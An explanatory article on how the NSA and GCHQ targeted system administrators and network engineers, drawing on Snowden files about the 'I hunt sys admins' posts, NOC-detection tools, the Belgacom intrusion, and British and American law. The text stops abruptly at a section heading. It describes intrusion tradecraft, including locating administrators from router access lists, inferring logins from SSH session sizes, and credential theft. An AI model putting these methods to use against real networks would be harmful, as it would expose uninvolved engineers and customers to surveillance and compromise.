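# How the NSA and GCHQ targeted system administrators and engineers, and what it means for AI lab staff

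## The leaked documents and the terms needed to read them

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret files that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA), where he worked as a contractor and system administrator. About 1,200 are now public. Most deal with signals intelligence, which is intelligence gathered by intercepting communications or breaking into computers. Many of the files come from the NSA's British counterpart, the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ). Both agencies belong to the Five Eyes, an alliance with the signals intelligence agencies of Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

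A handful of the files concern the targeting of system administrators, the people who keep an organisation's computers and network working. The agencies did not suspect these people of anything. The Intercept, the news site that published most of the relevant files, reported in 2014 that the NSA targeted them only because they controlled access to networks it wanted to enter.

### What an administrator can do

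Administrators can change a company's systems, while ordinary employees only use them. Administrators can create accounts, reset other people's passwords, install software on a thousand machines at once, and decide which computers may connect to which. Network engineers have the same kind of power over routers, the devices that pass traffic between networks, and "administrator" here includes them.

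A specialist at the NSA (2012) listed what an intruder could do with a large router, including adding a login, changing the routes that traffic takes, recording whatever passes through, weakening the encryption of private tunnels between offices, and replacing the operating system. The router's rightful administrator can already do more or less everything on the list. At a phone or internet company, those powers extend to the traffic of millions of customers, who couldn't easily tell if someone used them.

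Large networks have too many routers for staff to manage each one in person, so they run them remotely from a network operations centre (NOC), the office and machines a company uses to monitor and configure its network. A careful company also uses a setting called an access list to make its routers accept logins only from the NOC's internet addresses. Anyone who obtains a copy of the list learns which addresses the administrators connect from.

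In the files, "MyNOC", short for "My Network Operations Centre", was GCHQ's own room where specialists from different departments sat together to work on one operation. It had ten analysts' desktops, ten internet connections that nobody could trace to the agency, and a set of hacking tools. Readers can easily mistake the name for a target's control room.

### Copying traffic and breaking in

Agencies have two broad ways of getting communications. One is passive collection, which means copying traffic as it crosses cables, satellites or exchanges. This changes nothing on the target's machine, so the target has nothing to find. But an agency gets only what passes the points where it listens, and encryption can make the contents unreadable.

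The other way is to break into a computer and take what is there, which the agencies call computer network exploitation (CNE). It can reach stored files that never cross a cable, and messages before the sender's machine encrypts them. It is risky because an intrusion leaves traces. According to an internal presentation described in *GCHQ Summaries*, the researcher Parsons's catalogue of the published British files, all of GCHQ's break-ins must be deniable, so its operators work through intermediary machines. An operator who gets in usually leaves an implant, which is spying software placed covertly on a computer or router. Even friendly agencies have to coordinate their implants, because two on one machine can interfere with each other and more activity makes discovery more likely.

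Each method helps with the other. An agency can use copied traffic to learn whose computer is worth breaking into, and a break-in at a phone company can open a new place to copy traffic from. The NSA specialist's stated interest was in using passive collection to prepare break-ins.

To do that, an analyst has to find one person's traffic in a huge volume of data. The analyst searches for a selector, which is an identifier such as a webmail address, an account name, or a cookie (a small tag that a website stores in a browser to recognise it later). An IP address on its own makes a poor selector, because a whole office may share one and a provider may give it to somebody else the next day. GCHQ staff also use the term "TDI", short for target detection identifier, for much the same thing.

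Selectors matter in these files because of an attack called QUANTUM INSERT. It answers a browser's request for a web page before the real site does, and sends the browser to a server that tries to infect it. The agency first needs a selector to recognise the target's browser in passing traffic.

The end target is the person whose communications the agency actually wants. The NSA specialist used the term to distinguish an extremist or government official from the administrator of the network they use. The full phrase is useful because "target" alone can mean either the official or the administrator, and one GCHQ slide on lessons learned has the line "Network becomes Target".

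### The main documents

Most of what is publicly known about the practice comes from four sources: the NSA specialist's posts on an internal discussion board; two sets of GCHQ slides, *Automated NOC Detection* and *Mobile Networks in My NOC World* (both 2011); and a batch of papers about stealing the encryption keys of SIM cards, the chips that identify a phone to its network. The longest paper in that batch is GCHQ's *PCS Harvesting at Scale* (2010). The Intercept published all four sources.

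| Document | Written by | Written | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts including "I hunt sys admins" | A network specialist in the NSA's Signals Intelligence Directorate | February and December 2012 | March 2014 |
| *Automated NOC Detection*, 25 slides | The head of GCHQ's Network Analysis Centre and a senior analyst at the Canadian agency, CSEC | 2011 | December 2014 |
| *Mobile Networks in My NOC World*, 22 slides | The head of GCHQ's Network Analysis Centre | 2011 | December 2014 |
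| Eleven papers on SIM card keys, including *PCS Harvesting at Scale* | GCHQ staff | 2010 to 2011 | February 2015 |

These are very different kinds of evidence, and the most quotable, the NSA blog posts, are in some ways the weakest. The blogger wrote a five-part series in three days in December 2012 and signed off with moods such as "scheming". Colleagues commented underneath, 21 times on one post. The February post is an unrelated complaint about hacker conferences. Some of what he wrote describes his own habits at work and deserves to be taken at face value, but some of it is a proposal. He asked readers to pretend that a worldwide "master list" of administrators and their personal accounts existed, and then argued that such a list was possible, "at least kinda partially". He did not report that anyone had built it, and he named no network that the agency had entered in this way.

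There is good reason to think the posts are genuine. In The Intercept (2016), the journalist Peter Maass described a three-hour video conversation with their author, who had by then left the NSA for the security industry. The man refused to discuss classified details and had publicly accused The Intercept of endangering lives by publishing secrets, but he defended the reasoning behind the posts when Maass asked how he would feel as the target. Maass had read a fair number of NSA documents and found none with as much hacker slang, so the tone is evidence about one employee, not the agency. Maass also wrote that the man worked a step away from the people who attacked individual computers, so his posts are better evidence of how to find an administrator than of what happened next.

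*Automated NOC Detection* is stronger evidence of institutional effort. In 2009, the agencies' network analysts received a challenge to find NOCs automatically. The slides describe GCHQ's answer, a tool called NOCTURNAL SURGE, and an attempt in March 2011 to rebuild it on Canadian software. So two agencies had staff working on the problem more than a year before the NSA specialist wrote his posts. But the presenters call the tool an "early prototype", and several of their later steps are plans. The slides show that a working version of the method existed, but not that either agency ran it routinely across the world.

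Only *Mobile Networks in My NOC World* follows an operation from planning to results. It describes the break-in at Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecommunications company. Parsons reads the slides as partly an advertisement for the MyNOC way of working, which seems right, and a manager advertising his own team has reason to make its results sound good. But this manager also admitted that his centre had turned to MyNOC "due to lack of progress", and reported that the operators were close to the company's core routers but not yet in them. These admissions suggest that he wasn't simply boasting.

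Evidence from outside the leak also supports the Belgacom case. The Intercept (2018) reported that Belgacom's employees noticed email was not arriving and then found highly advanced malware in the company's systems. Prosecutors found that the spyware had communicated with IP addresses that included three owned by a British company, according to a newspaper account relayed in Security Affairs' *The Belgacom hack was the work of the UK GCHQ intelligence agency*. The addresses are weak evidence alone, since an intruder can rent a server anywhere, but they count for more because the leaked slides also point to Britain.

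*PCS Harvesting at Scale*, a 24-page technical report dated 27 April 2010, is the most formal of the papers. It has a method, trial results, conclusions and appendices, and its distribution list includes the NSA. The report acknowledges that the automated search missed some keys that analysts had found by hand. The other papers are mostly single slides and internal wiki pages, and should be read more cautiously. The Intercept (2015) quoted one slide on which a GCHQ author wrote of the SIM card maker Gemalto, "believe we have their entire network". Gemalto investigated and concluded that the agencies had probably breached only its office networks. The company had reasons to play down the damage, and no outsider has been able to establish how far the intruders got.

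A "doctrine" of targeting administrators can only mean a pattern across separate documents, since none of them is a manual, an order or a policy. Between 2010 and 2012, staff at different agencies who were working on different problems repeatedly chose to target administrators. Their choices were not fully independent, because the Five Eyes agencies routinely share tools and techniques. But the pattern also appears in an undated GCHQ presentation on break-ins in general, which The Intercept published in 2018. Parsons's summary lists attacking network infrastructure through administrators' machines among the agency's normal activities.

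### What the files leave out

The public has seen only the documents that journalists chose to publish. Parsons advised some of those journalists on redactions while at the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and he writes that certain "incredibly interesting" documents never appeared because publication would have harmed national security. The Snowden Digital Surveillance Archive, a university collection, is limited to what the news media published. A dozen striking files from such a selection could reflect either a daily routine or a few favourite projects, so nobody outside the agencies can work out how often they went through administrators and how often they used some other route.

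Journalists also cut passages from the files they published. The Intercept removed most of the fifth NSA post, in which the specialist explained how to detect other countries' break-ins to routers, to avoid helping those countries hide. The public has only short snippets of several GCHQ reports on Belgacom, and readers can date them only from the computer file names. Publication was also slow. Der Spiegel printed the first Belgacom slides in September 2013 (Gallagher, *U.K. Hacked Belgian Phone Company in "Op Socialist" Spy Mission, Snowden Reveals*, 2013), and the fuller set followed fifteen months later. When The Intercept posted further papers alongside the 2016 interview, emptywheel complained in *Shaping Traffic and Spying on Americans* (2016) that they should have come out long before.

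The agencies have not supplied the information missing from the documents. Asked about the hacking of administrators, the NSA declined to answer and sent a general statement about valid intelligence requirements and approved privacy procedures. GCHQ answered questions about the SIM keys with its standard statement that it does "not comment on intelligence matters" and works within the law. Neither agency disputed that the documents are genuine or corrected any mistakes in them, so an analyst's exaggeration from 2011 may still be accepted as fact.

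The main documents are also old. The newest is from December 2012, and the methods they describe were already becoming less effective when they were written. The SIM report notes that strong encryption was becoming common in the intercepted exchanges. The documents are therefore much better evidence of why an agency would want an administrator's account than of which tools would let it obtain one today.

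Since December 2025 an anonymous collective called Libroot has been going through every published Snowden file for details that the first reporters missed, and by late November 2026 it had posted ten sets of findings. Much of its work is enlarging screenshots and taking PDF files apart. It has reported, for instance, that an NSA presentation published by Der Spiegel in 2014 shows about twenty more telecommunications providers as compromised than were first reported. It also found two files from which somebody, presumably at The Intercept, had deleted whole sections about intelligence sites inside the United States. Other original files may therefore also contain passages that the published versions lack.

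The specialist's scheme in the NSA posts relied on DISCOROUTE, a tool that gathers router configuration files from intercepted traffic. In April 2026 Libroot examined screenshots of the same tool in a different NSA presentation and concluded that the agency had collected the full configurations of at least eleven routers belonging to the United Nations mission in Iraq. If Libroot is right, the NSA did have the kind of data the scheme needed, including data from the networks of an organisation that few people would consider an enemy.

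## Why the agencies chose administrators, and whether that was lawful

### The argument in the NSA posts

"We can't collect everything all the time," the NSA specialist wrote, so the agency has to choose which networks to monitor. Sooner or later, an extremist or official it is following will use a network it isn't monitoring, and someone then has to direct the collection system there manually. He introduced "my loyal friend, the sys admin" after describing this problem.

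His example was a target with a mobile phone on a foreign network. The agency might already catch some of the target's calls and texts as they passed through points it monitored. From inside the phone company, it could collect all of them, along with the phone's data traffic, and see which mast the phone was using at any moment.

Attacking the phone company's equipment directly is difficult because an intruder generally needs four things first: the layout of the network (which device connects to which), credentials for those devices, knowledge of restrictions such as access lists, and a general understanding of how the company has configured everything. An outsider would have to collect these one at a time, but the administrator uses all four at work and so already holds what the specialist called the "keys to the kingdom".

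Access lists also explain why he wanted the administrator's computer and not just a password. In a later post he looked at a router in Kenya whose password anyone could recover with a free web tool. The password alone did not let him in, because the router also had an access list. Forging a permitted address wouldn't have worked either, because the router would have sent its replies to the address's real owner. An intruder has to work from a machine that really has a permitted address, and the administrator's machine probably does.

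So when a target appeared on a new network, one of the first things the specialist asked was whether the agency could break into the network administrators' computers. He also listed what he hoped to find on them.

| What he wanted | What it was for |
|---|---|
| Network maps from the hard drive | Learning the layout without having to probe the network |
| Passwords, from text files or from software that records keystrokes | Logging in to the equipment as the administrator |
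| Full customer lists, ideally with each customer's IP addresses | Working out whose traffic is whose |
| Email with upstream providers, the larger companies that connect the network to the rest of the internet | Finding out which cables or satellite links carry the network's traffic |

He spelled out only the last use, but the other three are fairly safe guesses from his list of requirements. If the emails showed that the network used particular fibre cables, he would search what the NSA was already copying from those cables. If it used small satellite dishes, he would search the agency's intercepted satellite traffic. Breaking into one person's computer could therefore give the NSA access to a whole network's traffic without anyone having to hack a router.

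The specialist explained convincingly why administrators are useful, but his argument is much weaker as a justification for hacking them. He compared hacking an administrator only with attacking the network directly, and did not consider whether the agency could attack the end target's own phone. He also did not weigh how the intrusion would affect the administrator or the company's other customers. He was writing an informal blog post, not a warrant application, and may have thought such questions were someone else's job.

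His proposed master list is harder to excuse. It was meant to let the hackers start as soon as a network became interesting, but most of the administrators on it would have been running networks that no target had ever used. His stated reason for going after an administrator, that a target is on the network, would not yet have applied to them.

### What the head of the NSA's hackers said in public

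The nearest thing to on-the-record support came from Rob Joyce, who had run the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations (TAO), since April 2013. In *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (2016), a talk given on 27 January at the USENIX Enigma conference in San Francisco, he advised companies on how to defend against hackers like his. He later led the NSA's defensive cybersecurity work, and according to his consultancy, Joyce Cyber, he now advises companies that include OpenAI.

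Joyce described an intrusion as six stages, from reconnaissance to taking the data. During reconnaissance, according to The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016), his hackers identify the key personnel and the email accounts that matter. This resembles the specialist's approach, which also starts with particular people and their accounts. Joyce also said the hackers aim to know a network better than the people who built it.

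He returned to administrators' credentials several times. The Register reported that he was amazed at how often simple faults let attackers in, such as administrator passwords left inside scripts, the small programs that automate routine jobs. *Fast-Forward*, Markman's summary of the video for university IT staff, noted a heavy emphasis on "pass the hash". In this technique, an intruder reuses the scrambled form of a password stored on a computer, without having to discover the password itself.

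The fullest account of this part of the talk is SmartData Collective's *Disrupting Nation State Hackers With the Security Basics*. In its version, attackers seek credentials in almost any intrusion, and companies should give high privileges to only a few accounts and stop reusing one administrator login across many servers. The writer worked for Duo Security, which sells login protection, and so had a motive to emphasize logins. But eWeek also reported that Joyce treated the misuse of credentials as critical and recommended two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

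An administrator's login is valuable partly because it often gives intruders a path to the systems they want. Joyce said that intruders rarely land where they need to be and have to move through the network from their first foothold. *Head of NSA's Elite Hacking Unit* (Ferran, 2016), published by ABC News, reports that he called it deeply frustrating to be inside a network, know where the prize is, and have no path to it.

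People who heard the talk disagreed about its main lesson. Schneier on Security's *Credential Stealing as an Attack Vector* (2016) says Joyce's point was essentially that he gets into networks with stolen credentials. But in the passage it quotes, Joyce said only that persistence works without zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) and that many other ways in are easier and less risky. Hackett (2016), in *NSA Top Hacker*, took from the talk that the NSA prefers to wait for known bugs that a company has failed to fix.

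The two readings can be reconciled, because an intruder usually needs some other way in before they can steal a credential. Schneier cited the break-in at Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, as a case of stolen credentials. A commenter on the blog replied with the intruder's own account, in which the first step was exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a network device. The NSA posts also describe infecting the administrator's computer first and then taking the passwords.

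Hackett also pointed out that Joyce did not mention packet injection, the family of techniques that includes QUANTUM INSERT and that the specialist mainly relied on. None of these accounts has Joyce saying that TAO singles out administrators or goes through their private webmail. The talk is good evidence that the NSA's hackers prized administrators' credentials, but the leaked documents remain the only evidence that administrators were hunted as individuals.

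Some specialists doubted the talk was candid. Charlie Miller, who had worked at the NSA from 2000 to 2005, mocked the excitement on Twitter, and Schneier suspected the agency gave the advice because it thought it was too sophisticated to be slowed down by it. Even so, Joyce had little reason to exaggerate the value of credentials to people who could use the warning against him.

### People suspected of nothing

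The main objection is that spying normally starts with a person whom the agency has some reason to watch, and administrators gave it none. The specialist acknowledged this, calling administrators "a means to an end".

When The Intercept published the posts, it objected that the method found only "probable" administrators, so the NSA could hack someone with no control over the network. It also complained that the posts mention no safeguard against hacking an American who worked on a foreign network, although the agency may not deliberately target Americans without prior authorisation. This second complaint is weaker than it sounds, because colleagues writing for each other don't usually restate the compliance rules. But the NSA declined to explain how it avoided targeting Americans.

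The NSA instead sent The Intercept a general statement, which said that its protections cover foreigners as well as Americans. But the first test the agency named, that information must support "a valid foreign intelligence requirement", is about what the agency wants to learn, so information from a blameless engineer's laptop easily passes if it leads to a phone that the government has good reason to tap.

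GCHQ gave a similar answer, telling The Intercept for *How U.K. Spies Hacked a European Ally and Got Away With It* that a strict legal and policy framework ensures its activities are "authorised, necessary and proportionate". According to the article, a senior GCHQ official must approve any hack of a foreign organisation, and the foreign secretary sometimes has to sign off on the most sensitive ones.

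The British government made a fuller case in court. After the leaks, the campaign group Privacy International and seven internet service providers brought a claim against GCHQ's hacking. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment, *Privacy International and Greennet & Others v.s (1) The Secretary of State* (2016), sets out both sides' arguments. The government argued that hacking matters because targets increasingly encrypt their communications and interception alone no longer yields enough. Its lawyers also stressed a growing threat from terrorism. GCHQ admitted that about 20% of its intelligence reports in 2013 contained information from hacking. *Equipment interference*, a public page by MI5, the domestic security service, says that hacking is sometimes the only way to get the data.

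These are good reasons for hacking somebody, but weaker ones for hacking a bystander, because an agency can also get round the encryption on a suspect's phone by hacking that phone. To justify hacking an administrator instead, the agency has to show more, for example that it can't identify or reach the suspect's own device, or that it needs data only the phone company has. It can also point out that a government can order a phone company at home to hand over a customer's calls but has no such power over a company abroad, which may answer to a hostile state.

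That argument has some force, but a phone company's engineers can reach so much of its traffic that an intrusion meant to catch one person exposes a great many others. Whoever approves it has to weigh their privacy as well as the engineer's.

### British law

When the documents were written, GCHQ relied on the Intelligence Services Act 1994 for legal authority to hack computers. Neither of the Act's two main powers required the computer's owner to be a suspect.

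Section 5 lets a minister issue a warrant to interfere with "specified" property. The minister must think the action necessary for one of GCHQ's functions and proportionate to its aim, and must consider whether the agency could reasonably achieve that aim by other means. Section 7 covers acts abroad, including acts that an operator in Britain directs at equipment abroad. It removes liability under British criminal and civil law if the minister is satisfied that the acts are necessary and that their nature and likely consequences will be reasonable. A section 7 authorisation can cover a class of acts, and GCHQ had five such class authorisations in 2014.

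The 2011 break-in at Belgacom involved computers in Belgium, so section 7 is the more likely legal basis, but nobody has published an authorisation. The public rules were also limited at the time. GCHQ worked under a general code on covert surveillance and interference with property. The government did not release a draft code specifically about hacking until February 2015, during the Tribunal case and, the judges thought, apparently because of it.

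The Tribunal ruled on 12 February 2016. It decided questions of law on assumed facts, as it usually does so that it can hear such cases in public without making the government confirm what the agencies did. It therefore did not rule that any particular operation, including the one at Belgacom, was lawful. According to Privacy International's *Victory at the High Court against the government's use of 'general warrants'*, the Tribunal accepted the government's argument that it could use broad warrants without reasonable suspicion of individuals, and that one warrant could in principle cover every mobile phone in a British city.

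Privacy International then spent three years arguing that ordinary courts could review the Tribunal's decisions, and the Supreme Court agreed in May 2019. On 8 January 2021, Lord Justice Bean and Mrs Justice Farbey ruled for the group on the warrants themselves (High Court, 2021). UK Human Rights Blog's *General Warrants to Hack Computers Unlawful* (2021) explains that the court held that section 5 does not permit general warrants to hack computers. Privacy International reports that the judges drew on more than 250 years of opposition in English law to warrants that let officials decide whom to search.

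The ruling would have given a Belgian network engineer little protection. It requires a section 5 warrant to be specific, and a warrant for one named engineer's laptop would easily meet that requirement. Section 7 also expressly allows a minister to authorise acts "of a description specified", so the court's reasoning about section 5 does not easily apply to section 7.

Most British state hacking for intelligence now falls under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which calls it "equipment interference". The government's *Equipment interference code of practice (accessible)* (2025) explains how the agencies must apply the Act. An intelligence agency needs a warrant if the hacking would otherwise be a computer crime and has a connection with the British Islands. An operator's presence in Britain is enough of a connection. In one of the code's examples, which closely resembles the Belgacom case,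 an agency working from the UK installs software on a device overseas. The agency must now get a warrant, which a minister issues personally and a Judicial Commissioner, an independent judge, has to approve.

If there is no British connection, for instance because the operators are themselves abroad, the agency can still rely on section 7 of the 1994 Act, which requires a minister's authorisation but not a judge's.

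The 2016 Act leaves at least three lawful routes to an administrator who has done nothing wrong.

- The warrant can name the administrator. Section 101 of the Act, *Subject-matter of warrants*, covers equipment that "a particular person or organisation" owns, uses or possesses, and the person need not be a suspect.
- The warrant can name the company. Under the code of practice it need not then name any employees, whose identities "will be irrelevant" in many cases, though it must describe the type of equipment. The agency has to justify targeting a whole company when a few of its staff might do.
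- The warrant can name somebody else entirely. It then also covers whatever the agency must do to carry it out, including interference with "non-target equipment" on the way to the target's. The application should set out any such step that the agency can foresee.

Section 101 also allows "thematic" warrants, which cover a group of people who carry on a particular activity. Running a certain network seems to be such an activity, though this is an inference from the wording and no known warrant has used it that way. The civil liberties group Liberty challenged thematic hacking warrants in the High Court (2019), and the Act still allows them.

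The administrator's protection is the test of necessity and proportionality, which is fairly demanding on paper. The code of practice rules out interference if the agency could reasonably get the material by less intrusive means. An application should identify the people, or kinds of people, whom the operation will affect but not target, and explain why the intrusion on them is justified. It should also assess the risk to the network's security, with a specific assessment if the equipment belongs to critical national infrastructure. If the agency wants to tap live calls once it is inside a phone company, it needs a separate interception warrant.

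An official filling in that form could not write, as the specialist did, that the administrator is simply the easiest way in. It would also be hard to justify each name on the master list, since there would be no investigation to weigh against the intrusion. But the agency writes the application, and the minister and the judge consider it in secret. The engineer has no part in the process and will probably never learn of it.

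The code classes the data the specialist wanted to search, such as router configurations, IP addresses and account names, as "equipment data". When an agency gathers material in bulk from overseas, the extra safeguards on examining private messages do not apply to this data.

### American law

The protection US law gives a target depends mainly on who the target is and where. Since 2008, section 704 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has required a court order before an agency targets a "US person" (a citizen, permanent resident or American company) abroad by means that would need a warrant at home. The judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power, its agent, or its "officer or employee".

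An employee can qualify without having done anything wrong. The Act's definition of a foreign power also includes a body that a foreign government directs and controls, so an American engineer at a state-run phone company could conceivably qualify just by working there.

No judge is involved when the NSA targets a foreigner abroad. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, lets the NSA collect foreign intelligence under procedures approved by the Attorney General, which are the privacy procedures the NSA cited in its statement. The order does not require the agency to suspect the person whose computer it enters. In October 2022, ten years after the posts, President Biden's Executive Order 14086 added that signals intelligence must be necessary to advance a validated intelligence priority, and proportionate to it, whatever the nationality of the people affected. This moved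 the American test closer to the British one.

The distinction between Americans and foreigners makes The Intercept's worry about Americans more serious than it first appears. The specialist's scheme would have produced IP addresses and webmail accounts, which don't show a person's nationality. An American running a network in Nairobi would have looked like any other probable administrator until somebody checked.

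### The Belgian investigation

A British warrant makes hacking lawful only under British law, as the code of practice acknowledges. In Belgium the break-in at Belgacom was a crime, and the company filed a formal complaint with a federal prosecutor in July 2013. Belgium's federal police, its two intelligence services and its national computer emergency team joined an investigation code-named Trinity.

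The Intercept, working with the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, reconstructed the case from interviews with five people close to it. The investigators traced the stolen data to rented servers in India, the Netherlands, Indonesia and Romania. The hosting companies handed over their customers' names and their addresses in Germany and Denmark, but nobody by those names had lived there, and one address was a theatre. Some payments came from prepaid cards bought anonymously in Kent and elsewhere. In the malware, the investigators found the names "Daredevil" and "Warriorpride", which appear in the Snowden files as names of a GCHQ and NSA hacking tool.

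The investigators had no real doubt about who was responsible, but they thought this evidence was too circumstantial for a court. They put the leaked documents in the case file but did not treat them as direct evidence, because they had come through the press and were partly redacted. Snowden might have vouched for the documents, but a senior prosecutor, Frederic Van Leeuw, rejected the idea of asking him, on the grounds that it would offend the United States when Belgium needed American help against terrorism.

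Europol, the EU's police agency, refused to assist. Its spokesman later justified this by citing a policy that did not come into force until May 2017, more than three years after the Belgians had asked. Belgium's own position was also uncertain, because Alexander De Croo, the minister responsible for telecoms, suggested in January 2016 that the Belgian intelligence services might have agreed to the operation. He said he did not have access to all the facts, and nobody has produced evidence that the services agreed.

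By February 2018 the file ran to thousands of pages and was about to go to another prosecutor, Geert Schoorens, for a decision. The sources expected him to report to the Belgian parliament and close the case quietly, without charges, compensation or an admission from Britain. One of them said, "We could see GCHQ was behind it, but we knew it was never going ..." No charge is known to have followed.

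## Finding the machines from which a network is run

Before GCHQ could infect an engineer's computer at Belgacom, it had to find out which of the company's internet addresses the engineers used. A large phone or internet company has many addresses, most of them used by customers, and nothing in copied traffic marks an address as an administrator's. The agencies worked backwards from the routers. Somebody has to log in to a router to configure it, and the address they log in from probably belongs to an administrator. This gives the analyst addresses, but linking an address to a person is a separate job.

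### The Kenyan router

The NSA specialist explained the simplest case with the Kenyan router, which he said he had picked at random. Its administrator used telnet, an old, unencrypted way of controlling a distant machine by typing commands. When someone uses telnet to display a router's configuration, the router sends the whole file back as readable text, so anyone copying traffic along the route gets it too. The file can include the router's connections, passwords in scrambled form, keys for private tunnels and access lists.

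The NSA's DISCOROUTE tool extracted router configurations from intercepted telnet sessions and stored them in a database. The NSA's *VPN SigDev Basics* (2014), training slides with screenshots from spring 2011, says some configurations came from "active collection", which presumably means break-ins. The screenshots show a search form that let analysts look for an address anywhere in a configuration or only in its access lists, and filter by country or router maker. Results were also tagged if TAO, the agency's hacking unit, already had a foothold.

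In the Kenyan configuration, access list number 11 covered all the telnet lines and had fifteen entries. The specialist assumed that the router had an administrator, that this person used telnet (or the file would not have been in DISCOROUTE), and that they didn't want strangers logging in. He reasoned that the administrator might have written a list that admitted only their own addresses, and concluded that the listed addresses "probably belong to entities that administer that Kenyan network".

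"Entities" is a suitably cautious word, because an entry in an access list can cover one address or a whole block, and the block may belong to the phone company, a contractor or an equipment supplier. The fifteen entries are hidden in the published copy of the post, so outsiders can't check how good the guess was.

He then proposed doing the same for every configuration in the database. A program would find each router with an access list on its telnet lines and copy the public addresses from that list. It would have to ignore private addresses, such as those beginning with 10, because thousands of companies use the same ones internally. A router that accepts logins only from private addresses would have given him no addresses. He thought the program would be easy to write because the configurations and the agency's records of online logins were already in the same computing system.

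### Guessing from the size of an encrypted session

The specialist expected colleagues to object that competent administrators don't use telnet. They can use SSH instead, which does the same job over an encrypted connection, so an eavesdropper never sees the configuration or the access list in it.

He suggested measuring how much data the server sends back. A person with the wrong password receives the login banner (a standard warning to unauthorised users) and some prompts, and the server ends the connection after about three tries. After a successful login, the user runs commands and the server returns their output. Encryption hides the output but does little to disguise its length, so failed sessions should be consistently short, while successful ones vary and are usually longer.

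The specialist suggested 1,500 bytes, about 250 words of plain text, as a possible cutoff. If the server had sent more than that, he inferred that the login had succeeded and that the address at the other end belonged to an administrator.

Finding an administrator's machine doesn't require decrypting its SSH sessions, because the machines that carry a session need a readable address to deliver it to. Anyone copying the traffic can see both addresses, the time, the amount of data, and the port number, which is usually 22 for SSH. If one address has long sessions with forty of a phone company's routers every week, its user almost certainly helps to run that network.

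GCHQ was collecting data that could be used for such an analysis. According to its *Making network sense of the encryption problem* (2011), the agency was by then creating metadata on SSH and several other kinds of encrypted connection. Its network analysts hoped to use their knowledge of networks to pick out traffic worth trying to decrypt.

There is little reason to trust the 1,500-byte figure. The specialist asked his readers to "imagine" that an analysis had produced it, and he reported no test. He also left out the exchange of keys at the start of every SSH session, which can push a server's traffic above 1,500 bytes before anyone has entered a password. An analyst would have to measure real sessions and probably set a different threshold for each type of server.

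Even with a well-chosen cutoff, a long session shows only that somebody had a working login. Students use SSH to reach university computers, programmers use it to upload code, and backup programs use it automatically. A long session on a router is much stronger evidence of an administrator, because hardly anyone else has a reason to log in to one. The specialist wrote "server/router" as though the two were interchangeable, but his list would have filled up with ordinary users unless someone had first separated the servers from the routers.

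He also suggested that the NSA's defensive branch could keep a list of addresses that repeatedly fail to log in to many different servers, since each probably belongs to someone guessing passwords.

### The British and Canadian programme

The programme that GCHQ and CSEC analysts presented in 2011 had the same aim but used more kinds of evidence. Its four phases were at very different stages of development.

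| Evidence | What points to a NOC | State in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Router configurations | Addresses from which the router accepts logins | NOCTURNAL SURGE, an "early prototype" |
| Connection records | An address that exchanges management traffic with routers | A prototype database at GCHQ (5-Alive) and another database at CSEC (HYPERION) |
| Telnet sessions | A successful login followed by commands | GCHQ was collecting the sessions (TERMINAL SURGE) and working out how to sort them |
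| Bulk port scans | Addresses running the services a NOC normally has | GCHQ already scanned whole countries (HACIENDA), but had yet to develop the logic for picking out NOCs |

**Configurations.** The presenters listed seven services on a router that can reveal the NOC's addresses. They include Telnet and SSH, which are used to log in; SNMP, which a monitoring station uses to check on routers; syslog, which sends a record of events to a central server; and TACACS and RADIUS, which check usernames and passwords against a central server. A configuration often names these central servers, which a company is likely to keep in or near its NOC. NOCTURNAL SURGE looked only at the access lists for logins, so it worked much like the program the NSA specialist later proposed.

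CSEC's role was to help make the prototype more widely usable. GCHQ analysts visited in March 2011 to see whether they could model NOCTURNAL SURGE in software called PENTAHO and then build it into OLYMPIA, a Canadian system. Lux Ex Umbra's *CSE and hacking of telecom operations* (2014), a post on a blog about Canadian signals intelligence, describes OLYMPIA as a general tool that gave analysts automated access to many Canadian and allied databases. One slide has the heading "Pentaho - NOC Auto Detection", so the visitors apparently built a model, but no slide shows a finished version in OLYMPIA.

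The Intercept (2015), in its reconstruction of the Belgacom case, called PENTAHO a similar tool that the Canadians had developed, while Lux Ex Umbra wondered whether it was the commercial data-analysis software of the same name. The second explanation seems more likely, because the presenters said that both agencies already used PENTAHO and gave this as one reason the joint work was possible.

GCHQ searched by autonomous system, the block of the internet that one operator runs, while Canada's CSEC searched by country. GCHQ's approach suits an analyst who has a company in mind, whereas CSEC's could list every NOC the agency could find in a country. Australia's agency had the same underlying database design, so it could probably have adopted the tool easily.

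**Connection records.** Analysts "do not always get full configuration files", the presenters said, so they planned to use records of connections between machines. Each record lists the two addresses, the two port numbers and the protocol. The presenters' example was SNMP. A monitoring station typically contacts every router it monitors repeatedly, so an address that exchanges SNMP traffic with hundreds of routers is probably the station. The analyst could then look up that address's other activity.

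**Telnet sessions.** GCHQ collected traffic on port 23, the usual port for telnet. Some of it came from Yahoo's chat program, which could use the same port, and some came from people scanning for routers or guessing passwords. The analysts therefore looked for a successful login followed by commands.

Their examples cover both directions of traffic, because the two halves of a conversation can take different routes and an agency may copy only one. A router normally repeats back whatever the user types, so its half can be enough. In either case, the analysts assumed that the address at the user's end belonged to a management terminal. They wrote "in the NOC ?" (network operations center) beside it.

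**Port scans.** A port scan sends traffic to the target, whereas the three other methods rely on traffic that the agencies have copied. The scanner tries to open a connection to a numbered port. A computer with a service running on that port accepts, and one without normally refuses, so the agencies can find out what is running without logging in.

HACIENDA scanned whole countries. Kirsch, Grothoff and colleagues, in *NSA/GCHQ*, reported from leaked slides that it became a "standard tool" in 2009, that it checked for SSH and SNMP among other services, and that GCHQ shared the results with the other Five Eyes agencies. An analyst could have another country scanned by sending an email. The slides list 27 countries for full scans, and GCHQ scanned five more in part, according to iTnews' *British spy agency attempts mammoth hack*.

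Kirsch and colleagues concluded that every device had become a target. HACIENDA did scan indiscriminately, but scanning a computer is far short of breaking into it. By 2013, anyone with one PC and free software could scan nearly the whole internet in under an hour.

The better evidence is about what the agencies did with the results. In February 2010, 24 Canadian staff spent a working day looking for foreign machines that the agencies could take over and use to disguise their attacks, and found more than 3,000 candidates. CSEC had automated this search in OLYMPIA by the time of the joint work on NOCs, and its staff said they could find vulnerable devices in part of a network in under five minutes.

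### Combining the results

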